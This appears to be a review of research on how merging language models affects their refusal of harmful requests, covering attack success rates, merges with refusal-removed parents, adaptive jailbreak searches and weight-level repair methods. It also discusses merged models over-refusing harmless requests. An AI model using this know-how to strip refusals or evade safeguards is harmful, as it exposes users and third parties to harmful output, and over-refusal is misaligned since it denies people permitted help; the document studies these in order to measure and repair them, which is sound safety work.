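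Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. A static test uses a fixed list of prompts, while in an adaptive test the tester searches for prompts that work on the specific model being tested.

### One parent with weak refusals

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of merging when one parent refuses less than the other. It paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a specialist in science and mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model answered 1,733 unsafe prompts, and Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers and the accuracy on questions in the specialist's subject.

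| Model | Mistral pair: safe | Mistral pair: accuracy | Llama pair: safe | Llama pair: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| SLERP, manual search for settings | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, manual search for settings | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, automatic search on subject questions | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
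| TIES, automatic search on subject and safety questions | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

With manually chosen settings, the TIES merges were more accurate than either parent but much less safe than the general model. Unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 10.7% for the Llama pair and from 8.5% to 27.3% for the Mistral pair. Hammoud and colleagues used the general model as the ancestor, so each merge starts there and moves towards the specialist. A larger coefficient brings in more of the specialist's knowledge, but also more of its tendency to answer harmful requests.

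Most of these results are weaker than the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", suggests. The merges with manually chosen settings fell between their parents in safety, and the Llama merges were much closer to the safer parent. Safety fell most when the coefficients were chosen by subject accuracy alone. For the Mistral pair, an automatic search of this kind produced a TIES merge that was less safe than either parent. With WizardMath as a third parent, the same procedure produced a model that gave 49.1% safe answers, compared with 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% for its parents. A manual search with the same three parents and the same formula reached 76.5%.

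Hammoud and colleagues therefore added safety examples to the automatic search. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, collected the parent models' refusals, and searched for coefficients that made the merged model likely to give both those refusals and correct answers to the subject questions. This raised the share of safe answers for the Llama pair from 79.8% to 96.0% without reducing accuracy. With only 200 examples of each kind, the share still reached 95.6%.

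Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals for the search and judged the final answers, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge. No merge was as safe as its safest parent, and the method needs at least one parent that refuses reliably.

### What the added parent contributes

Hammoud and colleagues compared only a few sets of parent models. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, introduced the SkillSafe-Bench benchmark and used it to test 120 merges. They paired each of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) with each of two fine-tuned descendants. One descendant had extra training in mathematics, and the other was a public version whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse. They merged each pair using four methods, each at five coefficients.

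The static test used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models both classified the answer as harmful. The table shows the attack success rates for task arithmetic.

| Starting model | Added parent | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Maths | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
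| Qwen | Refusal-removed | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama | Maths | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Llama | Refusal-removed | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Maths | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Refusal-removed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

On Qwen and Llama, adding the maths parent did not raise the rate at any coefficient. The refusal-removed parent raised it steadily, to 0.61 on Qwen and 0.54 on Llama, averaged over the four methods. On Mistral, both parents raised the rate by about the same amount.

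Each merge added only one task vector, so task arithmetic at λ = 1 reproduces the added parent. The last column therefore shows that maths training had weakened Mistral's refusals before any merging. A smaller coefficient gave little protection. At λ = 0.4, Mistral's maths merge already showed about 80% of its full increase, and Qwen's refusal-removed merge about a third.

The four methods gave rates within 0.035 of each other. Ma and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety depends on the added task vector, not the merging method. This is true of their experiment, but merging a single task vector creates no conflicts between task vectors, so the steps that distinguish TIES from plain averaging had little to resolve. The method did matter in the manual searches by Hammoud and colleagues, where the share of safe answers for the Llama pair was seven points higher with TIES than with SLERP.

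Ma and colleagues attribute Mistral's result to weak safety training, which almost any change can erode. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found that this version of Mistral seldom refuses harmful requests, with a compliance rate of about 0.7 on one benchmark. But Mistral was the only weakly aligned model of the three, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of weak safety training from that of Mistral's other features.

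Merging in a harmless parent can also raise the rate on models that refuse well. When Ma and colleagues added a maths parent to Qwen2.5-14B at λ = 0.6, its static rate rose from 0.08 to 0.14. Merging the 7B Qwen model with a version trained on a broad set of ordinary instructions raised the rate from 0.20 to 0.28. These increases are much smaller than those from a parent whose refusal had been removed.

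Merging doesn't always increase compliance. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of models with ordinary fine-tuning and found near-zero compliance with plain harmful requests.

### Why the maths merges look safer

The maths merges of Qwen and Llama had lower static rates than the unmerged models, but most of the apparent safety gain from learning mathematics comes from how copyright requests were scored. These requests ask the model to reproduce a protected text.

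For requests to reproduce existing text, such as song lyrics, HarmBench's own scoring checks whether the answer closely matches the original. Ma and colleagues instead used the two judge models that scored all the other answers. These judges may record compliance when a model invents lyrics and presents them as those of a famous song.

The researchers then applied HarmBench's official check to a random sample of 50 requests, including 13 about copyright. The check flagged none of the copyright answers from the unmerged model or the maths merges, while the two judges had flagged 21%. The lower static rates therefore mainly reflect fewer answers that look like copyright violations. They are evidence that the maths parent did not increase compliance on these two models, but not that it strengthened their refusals.

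### Why low static rates mislead

Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, according to earlier research that Ma and colleagues build on. A model that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse. If the prompt leads it to start differently, it may give the harmful answer. A static test with plain requests shows whether the model starts with a refusal, but not how easily a determined user can make it start differently.

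Ma and colleagues therefore ran an automatic search on the sample of 50 requests. The search uses the model's weights to look for extra text that makes the model comply. In each cell of the table, the first rate is for the fixed prompts and the second is for the search.

| Starting model | Unmerged | With maths parent, λ = 0.6 | With refusal-removed parent, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.24 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
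| Llama | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.34 |
| Mistral | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.68 |

The maths merges of Qwen and Llama behaved similarly under fixed prompts, complying with 10% and 6% of requests. Under the search, the Qwen merge complied with 28% and the Llama merge with 12%. When Ma and colleagues ran the search for five times as many steps on maths merges that looked safe, Qwen's rate rose to 40% and Llama's stayed at 12%. Excluding copyright requests widened Qwen's gap between fixed and adaptive tests, so the scoring problem does not explain the gap.

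A second test framed each request in six publicly known ways and kept the most compliant answer. Qwen's maths merges complied with 66% to 76% of requests, compared with 22% to 24% for Llama's. In a third test, another language model rewrote the requests, and the rates were lower, at 16% for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

Ma and colleagues had planned to report a general gap between static and adaptive tests if the average gap exceeded 15 points. They found a large gap for Qwen and almost none for Llama or Mistral, so they dropped that claim and concluded that static safety does not predict adaptive safety. This conclusion applies mainly to models that comply with few harmful requests in static tests. A model that complies with a tenth of them may or may not be safe, but one that complies with half is unsafe whatever the adaptive test finds.

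Some of the gap exists because the fixed prompts are narrow. On Qwen's maths merge at λ = 0.6, one of the six framings alone had a success rate of 0.74, slightly higher than the 0.70 from choosing among all six. A fixed list that included this framing would have exposed the weakness without any search. Testers can therefore improve static tests considerably by adding common framings, though a fixed list still misses attacks designed for a particular model.

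A low compliance rate in one adaptive test does not prove that a model is safe either. Unmerged Gemma-2-9B complied with none of the 50 requests under the automatic search but with 64% of them under the six framings. Phi-4-mini showed the opposite pattern, complying with 28% under the search and 16% under the framings. The search can also score lower than plain requests, as it did for Mistral's maths merge, because the text it adds sometimes leads to a refusal or a useless answer. Reported adaptive rates are therefore minimum estimates of what an attacker could achieve.

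### Inherited weakness and weakness caused by merging

To find out whether merging caused the problem, a tester has to give the model the same test before and after merging. A high rate in an adaptive test of the merged model is not enough, because the unmerged model may have been just as weak. The table shows before-and-after results for several of Ma and colleagues' merges at λ = 0.6.

| Starting model | Added parent | Test | Before | After |
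|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | Automatic search | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | Six framings | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Maths | Six framings | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths | Six framings | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4-mini | Maths | Six framings | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4-mini | Refusal-removed | Six framings | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal-removed | Automatic search | 0.22 | 0.34 |

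The maths merges inherit much of their weakness from their starting models. This is clearest in Gemma, which complies with about 60% of requests under the six framings both before and after merging. Its static rate stays at 0.02, the lowest of the six starting models. Qwen2.5-7B was also weak before merging, with a rate of 0.48 under the search. Merging it with a programming parent barely changed that rate (0.50).

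Ma and colleagues suspected that merging might damage resistance to attacks while leaving simple refusals intact. Their results give little support to this for harmless parent models. The fall from 0.48 to 0.28 for Qwen's maths merge doesn't show that merging improved resistance either, because there was hardly any change under the six framings.

The results for Qwen2.5-14B are less clear. Its rate under the six framings rose by 16 points after the maths merge, but that is a difference of only eight requests, and its rate under the automatic search fell from 0.20 to 0.10. The increase in its static rate was measured on 400 requests, so it is better evidence that the merge caused some harm.

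Merging a model with a parent whose refusals have been removed can create a new weakness. Phi-4-mini resisted most of the framings before such a merge and complied with 72% of the requests afterwards. Its static rate, measured on plain requests, also rose from 0.12 to 0.42, so testing with plain requests alone would have revealed the problem.

A parent model's label is a poor guide to how dangerous a merge will be. Ma and colleagues tested six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B that were named or described as refusing less often. Before merging, their static rates ranged from 0.21, almost the same as the original model's, to 0.68. At λ = 0.6, a merge with the 0.68 version had a rate of 0.62, while a merge with a version at 0.61 had a rate of 0.46. Merging Qwen with another of the six, which its makers had fine-tuned to stop refusing, raised the static rate from 0.20 to 0.47 and the rate under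 the search from 0.48 to 0.62.

Testing each parent's refusals before merging is worthwhile, but the merged model needs testing too. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built parents that individually complied with about a quarter of harmful requests but produced merged models that complied with up to 85.4%. Ordinary merges of the unaltered parents complied with between 1.9% and 24.0%.

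If merging caused a weakness in refusal, a developer can avoid it by choosing another parent model or a smaller merging coefficient. Changing the merge will not reliably remove a weakness that the starting model already had, so in that case the developer needs a different starting model or further safety training.

### Refusing without recognising degrees of harm

A merged model can keep a high refusal rate and still lose part of its safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model with about a billion weights. They trained one copy to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests, then merged the two, giving each equal weight.

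| Model | Harm level correct (%) | Disguised harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Harm-grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept most of the refusal parent's behaviour and almost none of the other parent's ability to grade harm. They also inherited over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. The starting model failed to answer 7% of harmless requests, compared with 19% to 27% for the merges. A safety test that counted only refusals of harmful requests would show all four merges as a large improvement on the starting model.

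Choudhary and colleagues trace the imbalance to the size of the task vectors. In every layer, the refusal vector is four to five times as long as the harm-grading one. The two vectors are almost at right angles, so they don't generally change the weights in opposite directions. Where the parents did disagree on the sign of a weight, the refusal parent determined it in 73.5% of cases, because TIES favours larger changes.

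The difference may have come from the amount of training data, since the refusal parent had trained on about 262,000 examples and the harm-grading parent on about 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal parent on 9,000 examples and merged again. The DARE with TIES merge graded 20.0% of requests correctly but refused only 29.2% of the disguised harmful requests. The linear merge refused 58.8%, and its grading accuracy fell from 12.7% to 10.5%.

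The researchers interpret this as support for their explanation, but the evidence is mixed. If large refusal changes had been the main obstacle to grading, shrinking them should have improved the linear merge's accuracy. The grading skill may instead be so fragile that it disappears when averaging halves the weight changes behind it. Adding half of the harm-grading task vector to the starting model, without any refusal parent, would test this.

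The merged models may still represent the level of harm internally, despite their low scores. Every merge scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common levels. A likely reason is that the models often refused or gave an ordinary answer when the test expected a grade. A developer who needs the grades loses them either way, but restoring an answer format could be much easier than teaching the skill again.

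The experiment used one small model, one pair of parents and equal weights, so it is unclear how common the problem is. But it shows why a high refusal rate does not establish that safety training survived a merge.

### Merging back towards the pretrained model

Averaging an instruction-trained model with its pretrained version can make it less overconfident, but the pretrained version has had no safety training. Hu and colleagues measured how this kind of merge affects scores on two safety-related tests. They describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic text generation, on which higher scores are safer. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so lower scores are safer. As before, λ is the share of the instruction-trained model.

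| λ | Gemma-3-12B ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-trained) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Merging in even a small share of the pretrained model removed most of the ToxiGen gain from instruction training. At λ = 0.9, Qwen lost its entire gain and Gemma lost 28 of its 43 points. Gemma lost only one point on IFEval, so a developer who checked only instruction following would consider that merge nearly harmless. At λ = 0.5, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a default for knowledge tests, Gemma scored almost the same on ToxiGen as the pretrained model.

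ToxiGen may measure how well models judge toxic statements, although its description suggests that it measures how often they write them. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at four settings in a row, including the pretrained model and the merge at λ = 0.2. Four different models would rarely get the same score from free writing, but they easily could if the test asked for yes-or-no judgements and they gave the same answer nearly every time. The drop would then show only that the merged models had become worse at judging toxic statements.

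Hu and colleagues argue that a merge of this kind is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", where "base" means the pretrained model. Their results do not fully support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored higher on WMDP than both parents, and up to 2.6 points higher than the pretrained model. These differences are small and some may be noise, but the merging formula does not guarantee that a merged model's scores will fall between those of its parents.

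A plausible explanation for the higher WMDP scores is that averaging improves the model's answers to difficult knowledge questions in general, including those about dangerous subjects. The same Gemma merge at λ = 0.5 also beat both parents on MMLU-Pro.

Neither test measures refusal, the behavior that matters most for the claim. A pretrained model often fails to carry out a request, while the Gemma merge at λ = 0.5 follows instructions much better. If a merged model follows instructions better than the pretrained model but refuses only slightly more often, it could be more useful to someone with a harmful request. Measuring the attack success rate at each value of λ would show whether this happens.

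Hu and colleagues also argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the pretrained model. That argument applies to people who are looking for an unsafe model and can run one, but not to users of a chat service whose developer replaces an instruction-trained model with a merge. For those users, the merge should be compared with the instruction-trained model, and on ToxiGen every merge was at least 23 points worse. Hu and colleagues advise developers to test any such merge thoroughly for safety before using it.

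## Merging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. The model complied with none of the 520 harmful requests in the public AdvBench collection before this training, and with 30% of them after 500 training steps.

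Developers can mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, but the companies that build chat models rarely release the examples they used, and substitutes are often worse. Repairing the model by merging takes fewer resources. Developers average the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the aligned model, which is the original chat model with its safety training intact. This undoes part of every change that fine-tuning made, including the changes that weakened refusal.

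### Interpolating with the aligned model

Farn and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on the new task.
2. Interpolate linearly between the two models, where λ is the fine-tuned model's share.
3. Try λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and keep the value with the best score on held-out examples of the task.

The method needs no safety data. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four tasks. The last two columns give the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The aligned model's rate on this set was 1.2%.

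| Training data | Task score: aligned | Task score: fine-tuned | Task score: merged | Attack success: fine-tuned | Attack success: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical conversations | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Programming | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The merged models did better than either parent on every task and recovered most of the safety and instruction following lost in fine-tuning. The other two models in the study, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, usually lost less safety. Qwen's rate on HEx-PHI rose from 9.1% to 17.9% after reasoning training, and merging brought it down to 12.3%.

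Choosing λ by task score alone is risky. On the medical task, the SLERP merge of Llama scored only half a point higher than the linear merge but complied with 24.3% of the HEx-PHI requests, six times the linear merge's rate. For models this closely related, the two formulas give almost the same weights at the same λ, so the search probably chose a larger λ for SLERP. A developer could have avoided this increase in compliance by also testing the merged models on harmful requests during the search.

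Farn and colleagues used only plain harmful requests, so their results don't show whether merging restores resistance to adaptive attacks.

### Adding an alignment vector

Some specialists never had safety training. Their developers continued training a pretrained model on medical or financial text, so averaging them with that ancestor cannot give them refusals. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeAlign, which takes the refusals from a chat model with the same pretrained ancestor. It uses task arithmetic with λ = 1 to add the specialist's task vector (the domain vector) and the chat model's (the alignment vector) to the pretrained model. The method requires all three checkpoints but no data, and takes three or four minutes on one graphics card. Thakkar and colleagues tested it on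 medical and financial descendants of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. The safety columns give the percentage of safe answers to 659 requests that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. ORPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, in this case 7,000 pairs.

| Model | Medicine: task score | Medicine: safe | Finance: task score | Finance: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
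| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Chat model | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| Specialist after ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 49.6 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

MergeAlign made both specialists almost as safe as the chat model and hardly changed their average task scores. The comparison with ORPO is less conclusive, because the researchers used ORPO to train only a small set of added weights. When they trained the whole medical model, the share of safe answers on a second test rose from 81.5% to 89.6%, still below MergeAlign's 99.7%.

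The finance average also hides some losses. The merged model's score fell from 74.4 to 67.6 on numerical questions about finance and from 63.6 to 58.2 on finding names in text. A gain of almost nine points on judging the sentiment of financial news made up for most of these losses.

SLERP may have been less safe than MergeAlign because it dilutes the alignment vector, which MergeAlign adds at full strength. Thakkar and colleagues' own tests support this, since coefficients below 1 gave worse results. They suggest instead that SLERP causes interference by changing all the model's parameters, but this seems less likely because MergeAlign changes them all too.

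The method failed on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Merging it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made it worse at mathematics and less safe. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to weight changes. The same procedure made Qwen's code model safer with little effect on its programming ability.

### Repairing only some of the matrices

Merging whole models also dilutes harmless changes. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) try to find the harmful changes and repair only those. They work with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction, ΔW, for selected matrices. In their experiments, these are the query and value matrices in each layer's attention block.

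1. Train a separate safety model by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Between 500 and 1,000 examples worked best, and the developer can reuse this model for other tasks.
2. For each matrix i, subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference, V, is meant to represent safety training.
3. Project the fine-tuned correction onto the directions in V and measure how much this turns it:

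$$C_i=\frac{V_iV_i^{\top}}{\lVert V_i\rVert},\qquad \rho_i=\cos\big(\Delta W_i,\;C_i\,\Delta W_i\big)$$

4. If ρ is below a threshold of about 0.7, blend the correction with the safety model's:

$$\Delta W_i^{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\Delta W_i^{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_i^{\text{safe}}$$

With α at 0.7 or 0.8, most of the fine-tuned correction remains even in the matrices that the method repairs. The threshold selected 28 or 29 of the 64 matrices in the Llama models and 34 of the 56 in the Qwen models. The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. "Harmful answers" is the percentage of answers to DirectHarm requests that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

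| Model | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: fine-tuned | GSM8K: SafeMERGE | Harmful: original | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

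Three of the four repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat models, so merging brought in new safety training from the added parent as well as restoring old behaviour. The strongest alternative was mixing 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data, which gave harmful answer rates between 7.5% and 13.7%. The researchers chose the safest version of the added parent using the final test's requests, so SafeMERGE's scores may be slightly too good.

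They also compared their method with an interpolation like that of Farn and colleagues, using a weight of 0.5. The interpolated Qwen2.5 model scored 65.7 on GSM8K, and 17.7% of its answers were harmful. Both figures are about halfway between those of the original and fine-tuned models. Farn and colleagues found a much better trade-off, but they used different tasks and chose λ separately for each one.

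The choice of matrices matters, because large changes are evidently not the same as harmful ones. When Djuhera and colleagues selected the matrices that fine-tuning had changed most, Llama-3.1's GSM8K score fell to 42.1, and 17.4% of its answers were still harmful.

However, ρ is an imperfect measure of harm. The difference V contains everything that instruction training changed, including how the model formats its answers. ρ also does not depend on the sign of the correction, because reversing ΔW reverses its projection too. A correction that exactly undid safety training would therefore get the same ρ as one that repeated it. Djuhera and colleagues say a low ρ indicates a correction at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it, but under their formula only a correction at right angles gives a low ρ.

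### Estimating a safety subspace

SubSafe-Merge, by Ma and colleagues, looks for changes in a task vector that undo refusal and deletes them before merging. To find them, it uses a public copy of the aligned model whose refusals were removed by abliteration. Abliteration edits the weights to remove a single direction in the hidden state, which earlier research showed is largely responsible for refusal.

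1. For each layer, subtract the abliterated model's weights from the aligned model's.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by size, to find the k largest directions in the difference. Together, these directions, U, form the safety subspace.
3. Calculate what share of a task vector's squared length lies in that subspace:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert UU^{\top}\tau\rVert^2}{\lVert\tau\rVert^2}$$

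4. Remove that part and merge the rest:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}+\lambda\,(I-UU^{\top})\,\tau$$

Suppose a task vector has only two entries, 0.3 and 0.4, and the safety subspace is the direction of the first entry. The overlap is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and the projection changes the entries to 0 and 0.4.

The method requires a suitable abliterated model, but no harmful prompts or training. To check the subspace, Ma and colleagues removed its largest direction from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. The attack success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64, while GSM8K and MMLU each fell by only one point. The repair worked about as well with one direction as with eight.

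Task vectors for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law all had an overlap of about 0.001. This is no more than chance would produce, since a random vector in a hidden state with 4,096 components has an average overlap of 8/4,096, or about 0.002, with a subspace of eight directions. The task vector of a model with its refusals removed had an overlap of 0.99.

The second figure is high partly because Ma and colleagues built the subspace from a model made with the same refusal-removal recipe. The table shows their results from merging such a model into each starting model at λ = 0.6. The adaptive rates come from an automatic search on 50 requests.

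| Starting model | Test | Unmerged | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Static | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| | Adaptive | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Static | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| | Adaptive | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | Static | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| | Adaptive | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

GSM8K scores stayed within two points of the plain merges, but this is an easy test for the method. With an overlap of 0.99, the projection removes nearly the whole task vector, so the result is almost the starting model. The added parent also had no new skill to preserve. A harder test would use a parent that had gained a useful skill and lost its refusals, to see whether the method could restore the refusals while keeping the skill.

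Ma and colleagues also tested a variant, which they call SafeMERGE, that deletes a layer's entire update if most of it lies in the safety subspace. On Qwen, it performed about as well as the projection. This variant differs from the SafeMERGE method by Djuhera and colleagues, which blends in a safety model at layers where the update overlaps little with that method's own subspace.

### Where the projection fails

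The subspace contains the changes made by one method for removing refusals, and other methods change different weights. Ma and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has a static attack success rate of 0.20, with four kinds of additional parent model.

| Added parent | Overlap | Plain merge | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed with the same recipe | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
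| Refusals removed with another recipe | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary instructions | 0.034 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The last parent is the most serious failure. Its overlap is as low as that of a mathematics or law model, yet merging more than doubled the attack success rate, and projection barely reduced it. Its task vector is only about an eighth as long as the difference used to build the subspace, so a developer would not have noticed the risk from the vector's size or direction.

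A low overlap is therefore no evidence that a parent is safe. Another public version of Qwen, with an overlap of 0.002, complied with 42% of harmful requests before any merge. One with an overlap of 0.003 complied with 21%, about the same as the original model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing a parent with harmful requests detects more problems than measuring its overlap.

The method also left Mistral vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Projection brought its static rate back to 0.48, but its adaptive rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.66. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's own weakness, since a repair cannot be expected to make a model more robust than it was before merging. However, that weakness would explain an adaptive rate of only about 0.50.

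Chance may account for much of the remaining difference. Projection makes all three merged models nearly identical to their starting models, yet Mistral's adaptive rate was 16 points higher than before merging and Qwen's was 12 points lower. Each rate is based on 50 requests, so these differences amount to eight and six answers. Qwen's apparent improvement was also absent when requests were framed in six publicly known ways, which succeeded 76% of the time both before merging and after the repair.

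### Keeping reasoning and refusal together

Reasoning models often refuse less reliably than chat models, so developers may want to combine the reasoning of one with the safety of the other. Yang and colleagues tried this with ReasonAny, a merging method that selects a small share of each parent model's weight changes so that no weight is changed by both. They merged DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on safety data.

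| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 69.4 | 13.3 | 0.08 |
| Reasoning parent | 87.2 | 60.0 | 0.46 |
| Linear | 50.4 | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2 | 6.7 | 0.40 |
| DARE | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 33.3 | 0.08 |

ReasonAny matched the safety parent on HarmBench and almost matched the reasoning parent on GSM8K. It kept refusal better than difficult reasoning, solving only 10 of the 30 AIME problems compared with 18 for the reasoning parent. The step that selects safety weights contributes to the safety result, since leaving it out raised the attack success rate to 0.18 while the GSM8K score stayed at 86.1.

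DARE's perfect safety score does not show that the merged model is safe, because the model could no longer produce coherent text and the classifier used to score HarmBench answers does not label gibberish as harmful. A safety score is informative only alongside a test of whether the model still works.

A second safety test, which rates how harmful answers are (lower is better), leaves it unclear whether ReasonAny only matched its safety parent or improved on it. The paper's main results give ReasonAny a score of 1.19, almost the same as the parent's 1.18, but a later table gives 0.84 for what appears to be the same model.

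The main results for ReasonAny and the four repair methods do not include over-refusal. This matters most for SafeMERGE and ReasonAny, because both add a parent with extra safety training. In the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, the merged models inherited over-refusal from a parent trained to refuse.

A merged model could score well on mathematics or medical questions and still over-refuse, since over-refusal mainly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous. In an example from Thakkar and colleagues, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery. The medical specialist model explained how, while the MergeAlign version warned against it. They present this as a safety improvement, but a person could ask the question for an innocent reason, such as testing the grip of a shoe.

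## Taking the output head from another checkpoint

A developer can also keep a model's layers and replace only its output head with one from a related checkpoint. Copying one matrix is simpler than averaging whole models, and a developer might hope, for example, that an Instruct model's head would make a Thinking model refuse the same requests. No published study seems to report reasoning and refusal scores for such swaps between pretrained, Instruct and Thinking models, so predictions of the likely effects have to rely on the algebra of the model's last step and on experiments that resemble a swap in some respects.

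### What a new head changes

Let h be the final hidden state after normalisation and W the output head. The logits are W times h. If model B keeps its layers and takes model A's head, its logits become

$$W_A h_B = W_B h_B + (W_A - W_B)\,h_B$$

The first term on the right is B's original logits. The swap therefore adds the difference between the heads, multiplied by B's hidden state. This added term is small if the two models are closely related.

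A new output head changes the probabilities only if it shifts some logits more than others, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the new head lowers "yes" by 0.5 logits relative to "no", "yes" still scores higher where it led by 3 logits, but "no" scores higher where "yes" led by only 0.2.

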